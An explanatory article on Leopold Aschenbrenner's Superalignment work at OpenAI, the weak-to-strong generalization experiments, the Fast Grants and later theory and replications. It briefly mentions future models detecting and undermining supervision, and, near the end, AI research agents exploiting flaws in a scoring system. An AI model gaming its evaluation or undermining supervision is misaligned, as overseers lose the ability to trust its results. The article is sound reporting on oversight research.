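# Leopold Aschenbrenner's superalignment research at OpenAI and weak-to-strong generalization

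## What did Aschenbrenner do on OpenAI's Superalignment team?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is an AI researcher and essayist who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2023 and 2024. He belonged to its Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves and make them act as intended. In December 2023 the team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). Aschenbrenner was one of its twelve authors. The paper used a small AI model to stand in for a human supervisor and a much larger one to stand in for a superhuman system. The larger model, trained on the small model's output, usually did better than the small model. Aschenbrenner also helped to launch a $10 million OpenAI grant programme for outside researchers, which opened alongside the paper. OpenAI dismissed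 him in the spring of 2024 and disbanded the team a few weeks later.

### How models learn from human judgement

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions badly. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Finetuning is a much shorter round of further training that adapts the model to a particular task. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and adjust the model until its answers match.

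Nobody can write out the right answers for a task as loose as "be a helpful assistant". People can usually tell which of two replies they like better, though, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. Human raters compare several replies to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

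P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores are predicted to have even odds of being preferred, and a reply that scores 2 points higher than another has about an 88% chance. Once the reward model predicts the raters' choices well, it scores replies the assistant writes, and each round of training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

During that practice, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, so the raters' mistakes affect what the assistant learns. If raters consistently prefer wrong answers that look right, the reward model learns to score such answers highly and the assistant learns to write them.

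This matters little while people can check the work. In a talk the week the paper was released, its first author gave the example of a program that multiplies 2 by 2 and outputs 4 (Burns, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). The model might get such a program wrong, but a person can see the mistake. Burns and colleagues contrasted this with a future model that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater could not reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. Asking the model would not settle this, because the rater could not tell whether it was answering honestly. The rater could still choose a preferred response, and that choice would still go into the training data.

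### The team and its plan

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, by which they meant ability well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly the point where a machine matches people at all kinds of tasks. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and they chose it as the harder target because they were very unsure how fast the technology would advance. They defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved.

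Sutskever and Leike wanted first to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human. They would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use its work to align stronger systems step by step, since they did not expect people to align a superintelligence directly. The plan depends on the first automated researcher being trustworthy. If it is subtly untrustworthy, so is whatever it helps to build, and by then it may have produced far too much work for people to read.

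So most of the programme dealt with getting that first system right. For tasks that people find hard to judge, the team planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. It also wanted to study generalization, or how training on tasks people can supervise affects a model's behaviour on tasks they can't. To check the result, the team planned automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Last, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its checks caught them. In a footnote to the announcement, the team conceded that assumptions other than those about human supervision might also fail. For example, future models might detect the supervision during training and undermine it.

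The weak-to-strong paper came out of the work on generalization, and its authors describe it as a joint project of the "Superalignment Generalization team".

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over the following four years. The announcement is also the first public record of Aschenbrenner's work there. It lists Sutskever and Leike as authors and, under "Contributors", names only Aschenbrenner, followed by "others from the Superalignment team". He was evidently involved from the start, including in presenting the team to the public, but the credit doesn't show what he wrote or decided.

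### His part in the paper

Aschenbrenner is listed sixth of the paper's twelve authors. An asterisk marks him and nine others as "primary authors"; the two without one are Leike and Sutskever, who led the team. The main text and acknowledgements don't break down the work any further, although some papers specify who had the idea, who ran which experiments and who did the writing.

OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), lists eight authors, with Aschenbrenner third after Burns and Leike, and has a separate list of contributors. The split more likely reflects who worked on the post than who mattered most to the research, because the contributors include three of the paper's primary authors (Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar) alongside people who are not among its authors at all, such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If so, it is some evidence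 that Aschenbrenner did more to explain the research than his sixth place on the paper suggests. He also went with Burns to the event where Burns previewed the results, and Burns pointed him out to the audience as one of three collaborators they could talk to.

The only detailed account of the research itself comes from Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another of the primary authors. In an April 2026 post on X, prompted by Anthropic's use of automated AI researchers on the same problem, Kirchner recalled Aschenbrenner pulling all-nighters to devise techniques that would raise the score. This is one colleague's memory from more than two years later, but it is evidence that Aschenbrenner helped invent and test methods, which the author list doesn't show. It is not known which of the published methods, if any, began with him, or whether he proposed the central idea of using a small model as a stand-in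 for human supervisors, so the paper's findings can only be credited to the team.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

His part in the grant programme is much better documented. OpenAI announced the programme on 14 December 2023, the same day as the blog post about the paper, and set out the terms in *Superalignment Fast Grants*. The company offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience of alignment work, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the closing date, 18 February 2024.

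How much of the $10 million came from Schmidt is unclear. A commenter on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post about the programme attributed at least half of the money to Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but gave no source.

Weak-to-strong generalization headed the list of research directions. OpenAI also wanted work on scalable oversight and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with an "AI lie detector" as one hoped-for use. Other topics included:

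- honesty
- whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer
- robustness against deliberate attacks
- tests and testbeds for measuring all of this

OpenAI changed the programme in the last days before launch. In the talk that same week, Burns promised over $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper during the following year, and a further $7 million in grants. A note on the published transcript states that OpenAI dropped the prizes and put the money into the Fast Grants. The change made sense for newcomers, whom OpenAI wanted to attract, because grants would fund their work rather than reward it afterwards. Burns told the machine learning researchers in the room that weak-to-strong experiments didn't require huge computing power or a background in alignment, and that they could probably do much better than his own team had. OpenAI released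 code with the paper so that researchers could start at once.

The grants announcement lists eighteen contributors, with Aschenbrenner first, ahead of Leike. The list isn't alphabetical, so the order probably means something. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his blog For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for the support. These two sources make the grants the best-documented part of his work at OpenAI, and the only part for which the company listed him first and he也claimed credit himself.

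According to a *Research Highlight* profile from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which employs one of the recipients, 2,700 people applied and 50 received funding. If OpenAI paid out the full $10 million, the average award was about $200,000.

Zhiyuan Li, the subject of that profile, won a grant jointly with Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University in April 2024. They proposed to develop a theory of why weak-to-strong generalization happens and use it to design better training algorithms. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that OpenAI gave $133,000 to Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, for a project on weak human supervision. The topic and amount both fit the Fast Grants. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a paper on the technical side of regulating AI, one author acknowledges support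 from an OpenAI Superalignment grant, so some of the money went to people whose work ranged well beyond the weak-to-strong problem.

OpenAI appears never to have published a list of the 50 recipients, the sums they got or an account of what they found. Anyone who wants to know what the $10 million funded has to piece it together from university news pages and the acknowledgements of papers. The programme clearly drew many people to the subject, but without a fuller record, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the 50 projects advanced it more than the same researchers would have done anyway.

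### His dismissal and the end of the team

Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI was ending by the time the grants went out. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking information. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect its secrets from foreign governments, that he had shared it with members of the board, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for the firing. He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure, and disputes his description of its security. The dispute doesn't affect the paper, since neither side's account concerns the research.

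The team broke up within weeks. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* that the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other posts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had been on the team during a leave from his university, described this slightly more gently in *Openness on OpenAI*, writing that the company was splitting the team up and merging it into others.

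Leike left angry, writing on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said the team had an ordinary quarterly allocation, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds.

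One of them added that nobody had defined the pledge. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth. Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short from the beginning.

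Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The company later maintained that the pledge had covered safety work across OpenAI and that it was keeping it. The wording of the July 2023 announcement leaves some room for this reading, because OpenAI promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But the announcement's opening lines presented the team and the 20% together, and a co-lead of the team clearly thought it had received too little computing power.

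The shortage left the team with a narrower research programme than Sutskever and Leike had announced. The team completed the weak-to-strong paper, but according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman described a shift in OpenAI's safety work toward rigorous testing of the models then under development, with less theorizing about how to make far more powerful ones safe.

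## How did the weak-to-strong experiments work, and what did they find?

The team used a small model to supervise a much larger one on ordinary tasks with known answers. This let them hide the correct answers from the large model during training and use them afterwards to measure how much the poor supervision had reduced the large model's performance.

### Three training runs and one score

Each experiment had the same three parts. Burns and colleagues first finetuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task, such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is right. They then ran it on new examples and kept its predictions, mistakes included, as weak labels. The examples had to be new because a model can memorise its training answers, and the labels would then have overstated the supervisor's ability. For the language tasks, the team split each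 dataset in half and kept examples that shared a question in the same half.

They then finetuned the large model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of the same large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when its training labels are correct.

The student's score usually falls somewhere between the other two. The team's measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), gives its position as a fraction:

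PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. A student less accurate than its supervisor gets a negative score.

A small side experiment on images shows how the arithmetic works. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that named the main object correctly in 56.6% of photographs. The students were two newer vision models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses unlabeled images. The team kept these models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 photographs as labels, then tested the results on another 10,000.

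The smaller student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7% with correct labels:

PGR = (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58%

The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42%

So the larger student was the better classifier but had the lower PGR, because it had much more ability to recover. PGR measures how much of a model's potential survives weak supervision, so it can't be used to choose between two models. It is also sensitive to noise when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If they are one percentage point apart, half a point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 50 percentage points.

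The DINO models were pretrained without category labels, so the students could not have been repeating answers from pretraining. That possibility is harder to rule out in the language experiments.

### The models and the tasks

The team's main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was GPT-4 itself. The computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. The models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, so supervisor and student differed mainly in scale. In the paper, a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability. The series did not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

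The first group of tasks came from 22 public language datasets, covering areas including ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and the sentiment of film reviews. The team turned all of them into yes/no questions. For example, a multiple-choice science question became several items, each asking whether one of the possible answers was correct. The team balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%. The weak labels for these tasks were probabilities, such as a 0.3 chance of "yes", which preserve some information about the supervisor's confidence.

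The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model received the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next move. The weak label was the move the small model rated most likely. The team trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, then tested on 5,000 more.

The last task was reward modelling, or predicting which reply a human rater prefers. The team used OpenAI's proprietary ChatGPT comparison data, so outsiders can't repeat this part exactly. The team measured only how often the reward model agreed with the human raters. It did not use the reward model to train an assistant, which is the next step in full RLHF.

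### Results without any correction

The simplest method, naive finetuning, trains the student on the weak labels as if they were correct. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of model sizes the team tried, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with naive finetuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Above 20% even across very wide gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
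| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | Little change |

The language results were the most encouraging. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model labelled its data. With the smallest supervisor, the median recovery was about 25%. Results varied considerably between datasets, but readers can't tell which did well because the team, citing confidentiality, replaced the dataset names with numbers in the detailed plots.

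On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap for a given supervisor, and accuracy levelled off, so results got worse as the experiment came closer to the situation that worried the team. GPT-4's pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, so the large models could already solve many puzzles before finetuning. In some cases, a student with a much weaker supervisor ended up solving fewer puzzles than the same model had solved without finetuning. It could still get a positive PGR, because the formula compares the student with its supervisor and not with its own starting point.

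The reward modelling result matters most for the argument about RLHF. When a small model stood in for the human raters, the student became only slightly better at judging replies than the small model. If people supervising a superhuman model got a similar result, its reward model would judge replies about as well as they do and miss much of what they miss, even where the underlying model could detect it.

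From this the team concluded that RLHF would need new techniques to work on superhuman models. Burns and colleagues wrote in the December 2023 version's list of findings that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to such models, but changed this to "may scale poorly" in the version they presented at a machine learning conference in 2024. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the result comes from one company's data and concerns the accuracy of reward models, not the behaviour of assistants trained with them. Aschenbrenner dropped the hedge in his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, writing in a caption in *IIIc. Superalignment* that human supervision of the RLHF kind "won't scale to superintelligence".

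### Letting the student overrule its labels

Naive finetuning pushes the student to copy its supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, the team added an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for keeping its own answers when they differ from the supervisor's.

A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Here the basic loss is cross-entropy (CE), which is lowest when the student's probability equals the label. If the supervisor puts a 0.3 chance on an answer being correct, naive finetuning pulls the student towards 0.3, whatever its own estimate was. The new loss mixes in a second term:

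loss = (1 − a) × CE(student, weak label) + a × CE(student, student's hardened answer)

The hardened answer is the student's own probability rounded to a definite 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above or below a threshold. The number a sets how much weight that answer gets. The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy loss with a blended target:

target = (1 − a) × weak label + a × hardened answer

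Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's estimate is 0.8, and 0.8 is above the threshold, so the hardened answer is 1. With a = 0.75, the target is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

Naive finetuning would have lowered the student's prediction from 0.8 to 0.3, while the confidence loss raises it slightly. At a = 0.75, no weak label can move the target to the other side of 0.5, because even a weak label of 0 gives a target of 0.75 here.

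This could produce a student that just confirms its initial answers, so the team added two safeguards. It raised a, the weight on the student's own answers, gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the weak labels could establish the task first. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The team also reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the examples counted as "yes", which stopped the student from drifting towards one answer for everything.

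This second safeguard limits where the method can be used, because it relies on the team knowing that half the correct answers in its datasets were "yes". With an uneven split, researchers would have to estimate the proportion from the weak labels, and the approach becomes impractical for tasks with many possible answers.

On the language tasks, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. In OpenAI's blog post, Burns and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The team had chosen the method's settings using smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets, so it had not tuned them to improve GPT-4's results.

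But the benefit depended on a wide gap between supervisor and student, and with smaller students the method did slightly worse than naive finetuning. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, later tried it with a student of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a supervisor of half a billion. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to be statistically significant, which is roughly what one would expect at this size from the original results. The more serious limitation is that the method didn't work on ChatGPT preference data, where naive finetuning had done worst.

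### Smaller steps and better preparation

The team also tried bootstrapping, in which the smallest model supervised a slightly larger one rather than the largest. That model then labelled data for the next size up, and so on. Sutskever and Leike's plan for superintelligence relied on something similar.

The team tested this on chess with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. It worked well, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with model size past the point where it had levelled off with naive finetuning. In preliminary tests, the method produced small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modelling.

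The naive results suggest why bootstrapping helped most on chess. There, PGR was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so several short steps worked better than one long one. On the other tasks, PGR held steady or even rose as the gap widened, which left little for the short steps to improve. This is fairly thin evidence for the wider plan, because bootstrapping clearly helped on only one of the three tasks and the final models were still well within the range that people could check.

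For reward modelling, the team had more success with generative finetuning. Before giving the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad replies. The team removed the human ratings, so this step did not directly teach the student which replies people preferred. They hoped that familiarity with such conversations would make the difference between good and bad replies easier to bring out with the weak labels.

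This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra training also improved models that learned from correct labels, so the team compared the student with a ceiling model that had received the same training, to avoid overstating the gain. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and the team acknowledged that this could have given the student some help that a real superhuman model wouldn't get.

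The team could raise PGR on this task to between 30% and 40% by also stopping training at the best possible moment. It found that moment by checking the student against correct labels, which it called cheating because nobody would have those labels in the real case. The result shows that better performance was possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a way to achieve it without those labels.

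People still found it difficult to predict preferences with these methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Wen, Qiu, Kirchner, Leike and colleagues, returned to the problem with small open models and public preference data. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 23%. A team of AI agents then reached 97% on the same task. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale Anthropic model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

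### What didn't help

None of the original team's methods worked on every task, and the team presented them as proofs of concept, not methods ready to deploy. It also reported a fairly long list of ideas that helped little or not at all. Several were standard ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, did not help either. Asking the student to give consistent answers when a question was reworded also did not help, at least on the datasets the team tried. The team had not tuned all of these ideas carefully, so some may work better than the early tests suggest.

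Prompting was more competitive. The team put five weakly labeled examples in the student's prompt instead of finetuning it. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive finetuning, but finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better.

To reduce label errors, the team tried training only on the 5% to 20% of labels with the highest supervisor confidence. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, presumably because losing so much training data then did more harm than the remaining errors.

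Filtering like this also tends to leave the student with easier examples, and the team separately tested whether easy examples are enough. These experiments used only correct labels, to exclude the effect of the supervisor's errors. Chess models finetuned only on easy puzzles solved more of the full test set than they had before finetuning. But on the hardest puzzles, rated above 2000 on the scale Lichess uses for players, they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

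## Why does a student outperform its supervisor, and has the result held up?

Training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious why the student should end up more accurate than the model that produced them. Burns and colleagues attributed the improvement to what the student had already learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, they argued, should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for. The weak labels then only need to pick out the task from everything else the model has learned, and labels that are right most of the time can do this.

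The student may instead learn to predict its supervisor's answers. With unlimited training data, it should eventually do this perfectly, which would reduce PGR to zero. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the correct answers, because the heuristics also explain the wrong labels. But pretraining gives the student a prior that favors the correct answers, and a short finetuning run may not supply enough evidence to override it.

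### Signs of imitation and of prior knowledge

The original experiments contain evidence of both. To measure imitation, the team counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to test questions. With naive finetuning, their rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10% of the answers must be mistakes they share.

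Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task. On the language tasks, the drop was clearest on questions the supervisor had got wrong. This surprised the team, because a larger model has more capacity to reproduce its training labels, including the errors. But a student that disagrees with a wrong answer to a yes/no question must be right, so the finding partly restates the accuracy results.

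When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling, the decline started before the student had seen every example once, so it must have been learning a pattern in the errors rather than memorising individual examples.

On the language tasks, stopping training at the ideal moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR compared with training to the end. It would have added 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched a separate set of weak labels, which developers could do in practice. In reward modelling, ideal stopping would have added only about 5 points. The confidence loss reduced this overfitting on the language tasks, as expected if it helps the student resist its supervisor's errors.

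The best evidence for prior knowledge comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input while the model itself stays fixed. Its accuracy indicates how directly those activations encode a concept. Burns and colleagues compared three ways of using correct labels on a selection of the language tasks:

| What the team did with the large model | Average accuracy |
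|---|---|
| Trained a probe on the original model | 72% |
| Finetuned on weak labels, then trained a probe | 78% |
| Finetuned the whole model | 82% |

Finetuning on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, closing 60% of the gap between the first and last methods. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the naively finetuned student's own answers, so the activations contained information that those answers did not reflect. The probe needed correct labels, so it is a diagnostic and not a usable method. It is hard to tell from accuracy alone how much of the improvement came from old knowledge becoming accessible and how much came from new knowledge.

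Results from prompting support the same explanation. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as after finetuning on correct labels. Five examples are too few to teach a model much science, though they can show it what kind of answer to give.

### Which mistakes the student learns

Whether the student can predict where the wrong labels will occur matters more than how many there are. The team tested this on science questions with a supervisor that the student could copy exactly. Both were simple classifiers that used activations from the same mid-sized model, but the supervisor received only some of the activations and the student received all of them. The student barely improved on its supervisor.

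The team then randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the full set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

Random errors cancel out. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar questions are still correct, so a student that fits the labels well will favour the right answer with about 70% confidence. But if the wrong labels all belong to the longest questions, the student fits the labels best by answering short questions correctly and long ones incorrectly, and more data only strengthens this pattern.

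This account fits a case that combines random and systematic errors. When the team added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise.

The team also ran a version of this test on its other language datasets, changing which labels were wrong while keeping label accuracy fixed, and PGR varied enormously. Students learned errors much faster when the errors were placed on the longest questions than when they came from a real weak model. With random errors, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The PGR scores in the main experiments therefore depend on both the number and the kind of mistakes that small language models make.

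### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the main theoretical account. They considered tasks with numerical answers and measured error as the average squared difference from the truth. Misfit is the same quantity measured between the trained student's answers and the weak labels. They proved that

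student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. The proof requires several assumptions:

- Training minimises squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if finetuning changes only a model's final linear layer.
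- The set contains the correct function.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels across all possible data, not just a sample.

The proof is geometric. It treats each function as a point in space and the set of functions the student can learn as a solid region with no dents. The true function lies inside this region, and the supervisor usually lies outside it. Training places the student at the point in the region closest to the supervisor.

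The student, the supervisor and the truth form a triangle. The angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the student could take a small step towards the truth and also get closer to the supervisor, so it would not have been at the closest point to the supervisor. By an extension of Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the side opposite that angle, between the supervisor and the truth, is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. The errors are squared distances, so this gives the inequality.

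This also helps explain the tests with artificial errors. A supervisor that the student can copy exactly is already inside the region, so the closest point is the supervisor itself. Misfit is then zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Random errors lie far from anything the student can represent, so most of them disappear when the student moves to the closest point.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version, with extra error terms, for finite data and a student that can only approximate the truth. In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the improvement was close to the misfit. But when they swapped the models, so that the supervisor had the better internal representation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost, so disagreement is a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the truth.

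The theorem did not cover classification, which made up most of the original experiments. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to cross-entropy, the loss used in those experiments, and partly relaxed the convexity assumption. The original theorem still does not cover finetuning every layer of GPT-4, because it requires a fixed internal representation and such finetuning changes that representation.

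Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed that a supervisor's accuracy reveals little about its usefulness. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. They also constructed two situations with identical inputs, weak labels and student answers, where the same supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other. No amount of data can distinguish the two situations without any correct labels.

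### What pretraining contributes

These theorems mostly take the student's internal representation as given. Yao, Wang and colleagues asked where a good representation comes from in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). In their mathematical model, the right answer depends on a single direction in a very high-dimensional space. A student with random starting weights points almost at right angles to that direction, and noise overwhelms the signal during training even if every label is correct.

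They modeled pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the right one, training on weak labels can bring the student closer, until the supervisor's errors prevent further progress.

Yao and colleagues then tested 154 versions of the open model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. They used labels from a smaller model to train each version to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless. Early versions did badly, later ones overtook the supervisor, and performance eventually levelled off.

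The student did better when a linear probe could more accurately detect the relevant concept in the activations. This is somewhat expected, because the student was itself a linear classifier on fixed activations. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining matters, but a model that has learned very little would probably do badly even with correct labels.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) came closer to proving that weak labels draw out latent knowledge. Their student is a small neural network that encodes roughly where to look for a feature but not the feature itself. They proved that training on a weak model's output can teach the student this feature while leaving its other knowledge largely intact. Ordinary finetuning could overwrite that other knowledge when the tasks were related.

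The proof relies on some departures from OpenAI's method. For example, the student generates its own training inputs, and the weak model's output is transformed before training. The proof also guarantees accuracy on the target feature only up to the weak model's level. The student's proven advantage is that it learns the task while keeping its other abilities, which is a weaker result than becoming more accurate than its supervisor at the task.

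A student may not need to be a stronger model to outperform its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a linear teacher and student with the same capacity and training method. The student could still outperform the teacher if the number of weak labels was in an intermediate range. It learned too little from fewer labels and picked up the teacher's noise with more. Some of the improvement in language models could therefore come from limited training data, although this would not easily explain why larger students copy fewer errors.

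None of this implies that weak labels can recover everything. In label refinement, a popular improvement, the strong model sees some weakly labeled examples and writes new labels for its own training. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this method using a theoretical model in which each answer depends on a hidden concept, and alignment changes how often the model uses each concept.

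Somerstep and colleagues proved that both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave some error that more data cannot remove. With refinement, the weak examples don't fully identify which concept is right, so the strong model keeps giving some weight to the wrong ones. An idealised procedure could avoid the problem by working backwards from the weak labels to the mix of concepts, but they don't expect it to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

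### Replication with open models

Outside OpenAI, the basic result has held up well on language tasks. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. These models come from different companies, whereas OpenAI's supervisors and students shared a design and pretraining data. EleutherAI tested 25 datasets, including OpenAI's original 22, and excluded four on which all the models were nearly perfect. PGR was positive on the other 21.

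The methods for improving on this result did less well. The confidence loss showed no clear benefit (p = 0.135), though EleutherAI cautioned that its models may have been too small to show one.

Other ideas failed more clearly. Having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy did not consistently improve results. Neither did using probes to remove or replace suspicious labels, which did very badly on some datasets. EleutherAI suggested that the basic method may extract nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. This could be true even where the student falls short of the strong ceiling, because the ceiling model may have learned something new from the correct labels it was trained on.

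This shortfall is common. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which weak labels to rely on, cites several studies in which students beat their supervisors but still did worse than models trained on correct labels.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which could each write code, train models and share findings. The agents used a half-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter model on a chat-preference task.

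The agents raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the people were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their choices. They also exploited flaws in the scoring, though Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected this.

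The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. Following a fixed research procedure also worsened their results.

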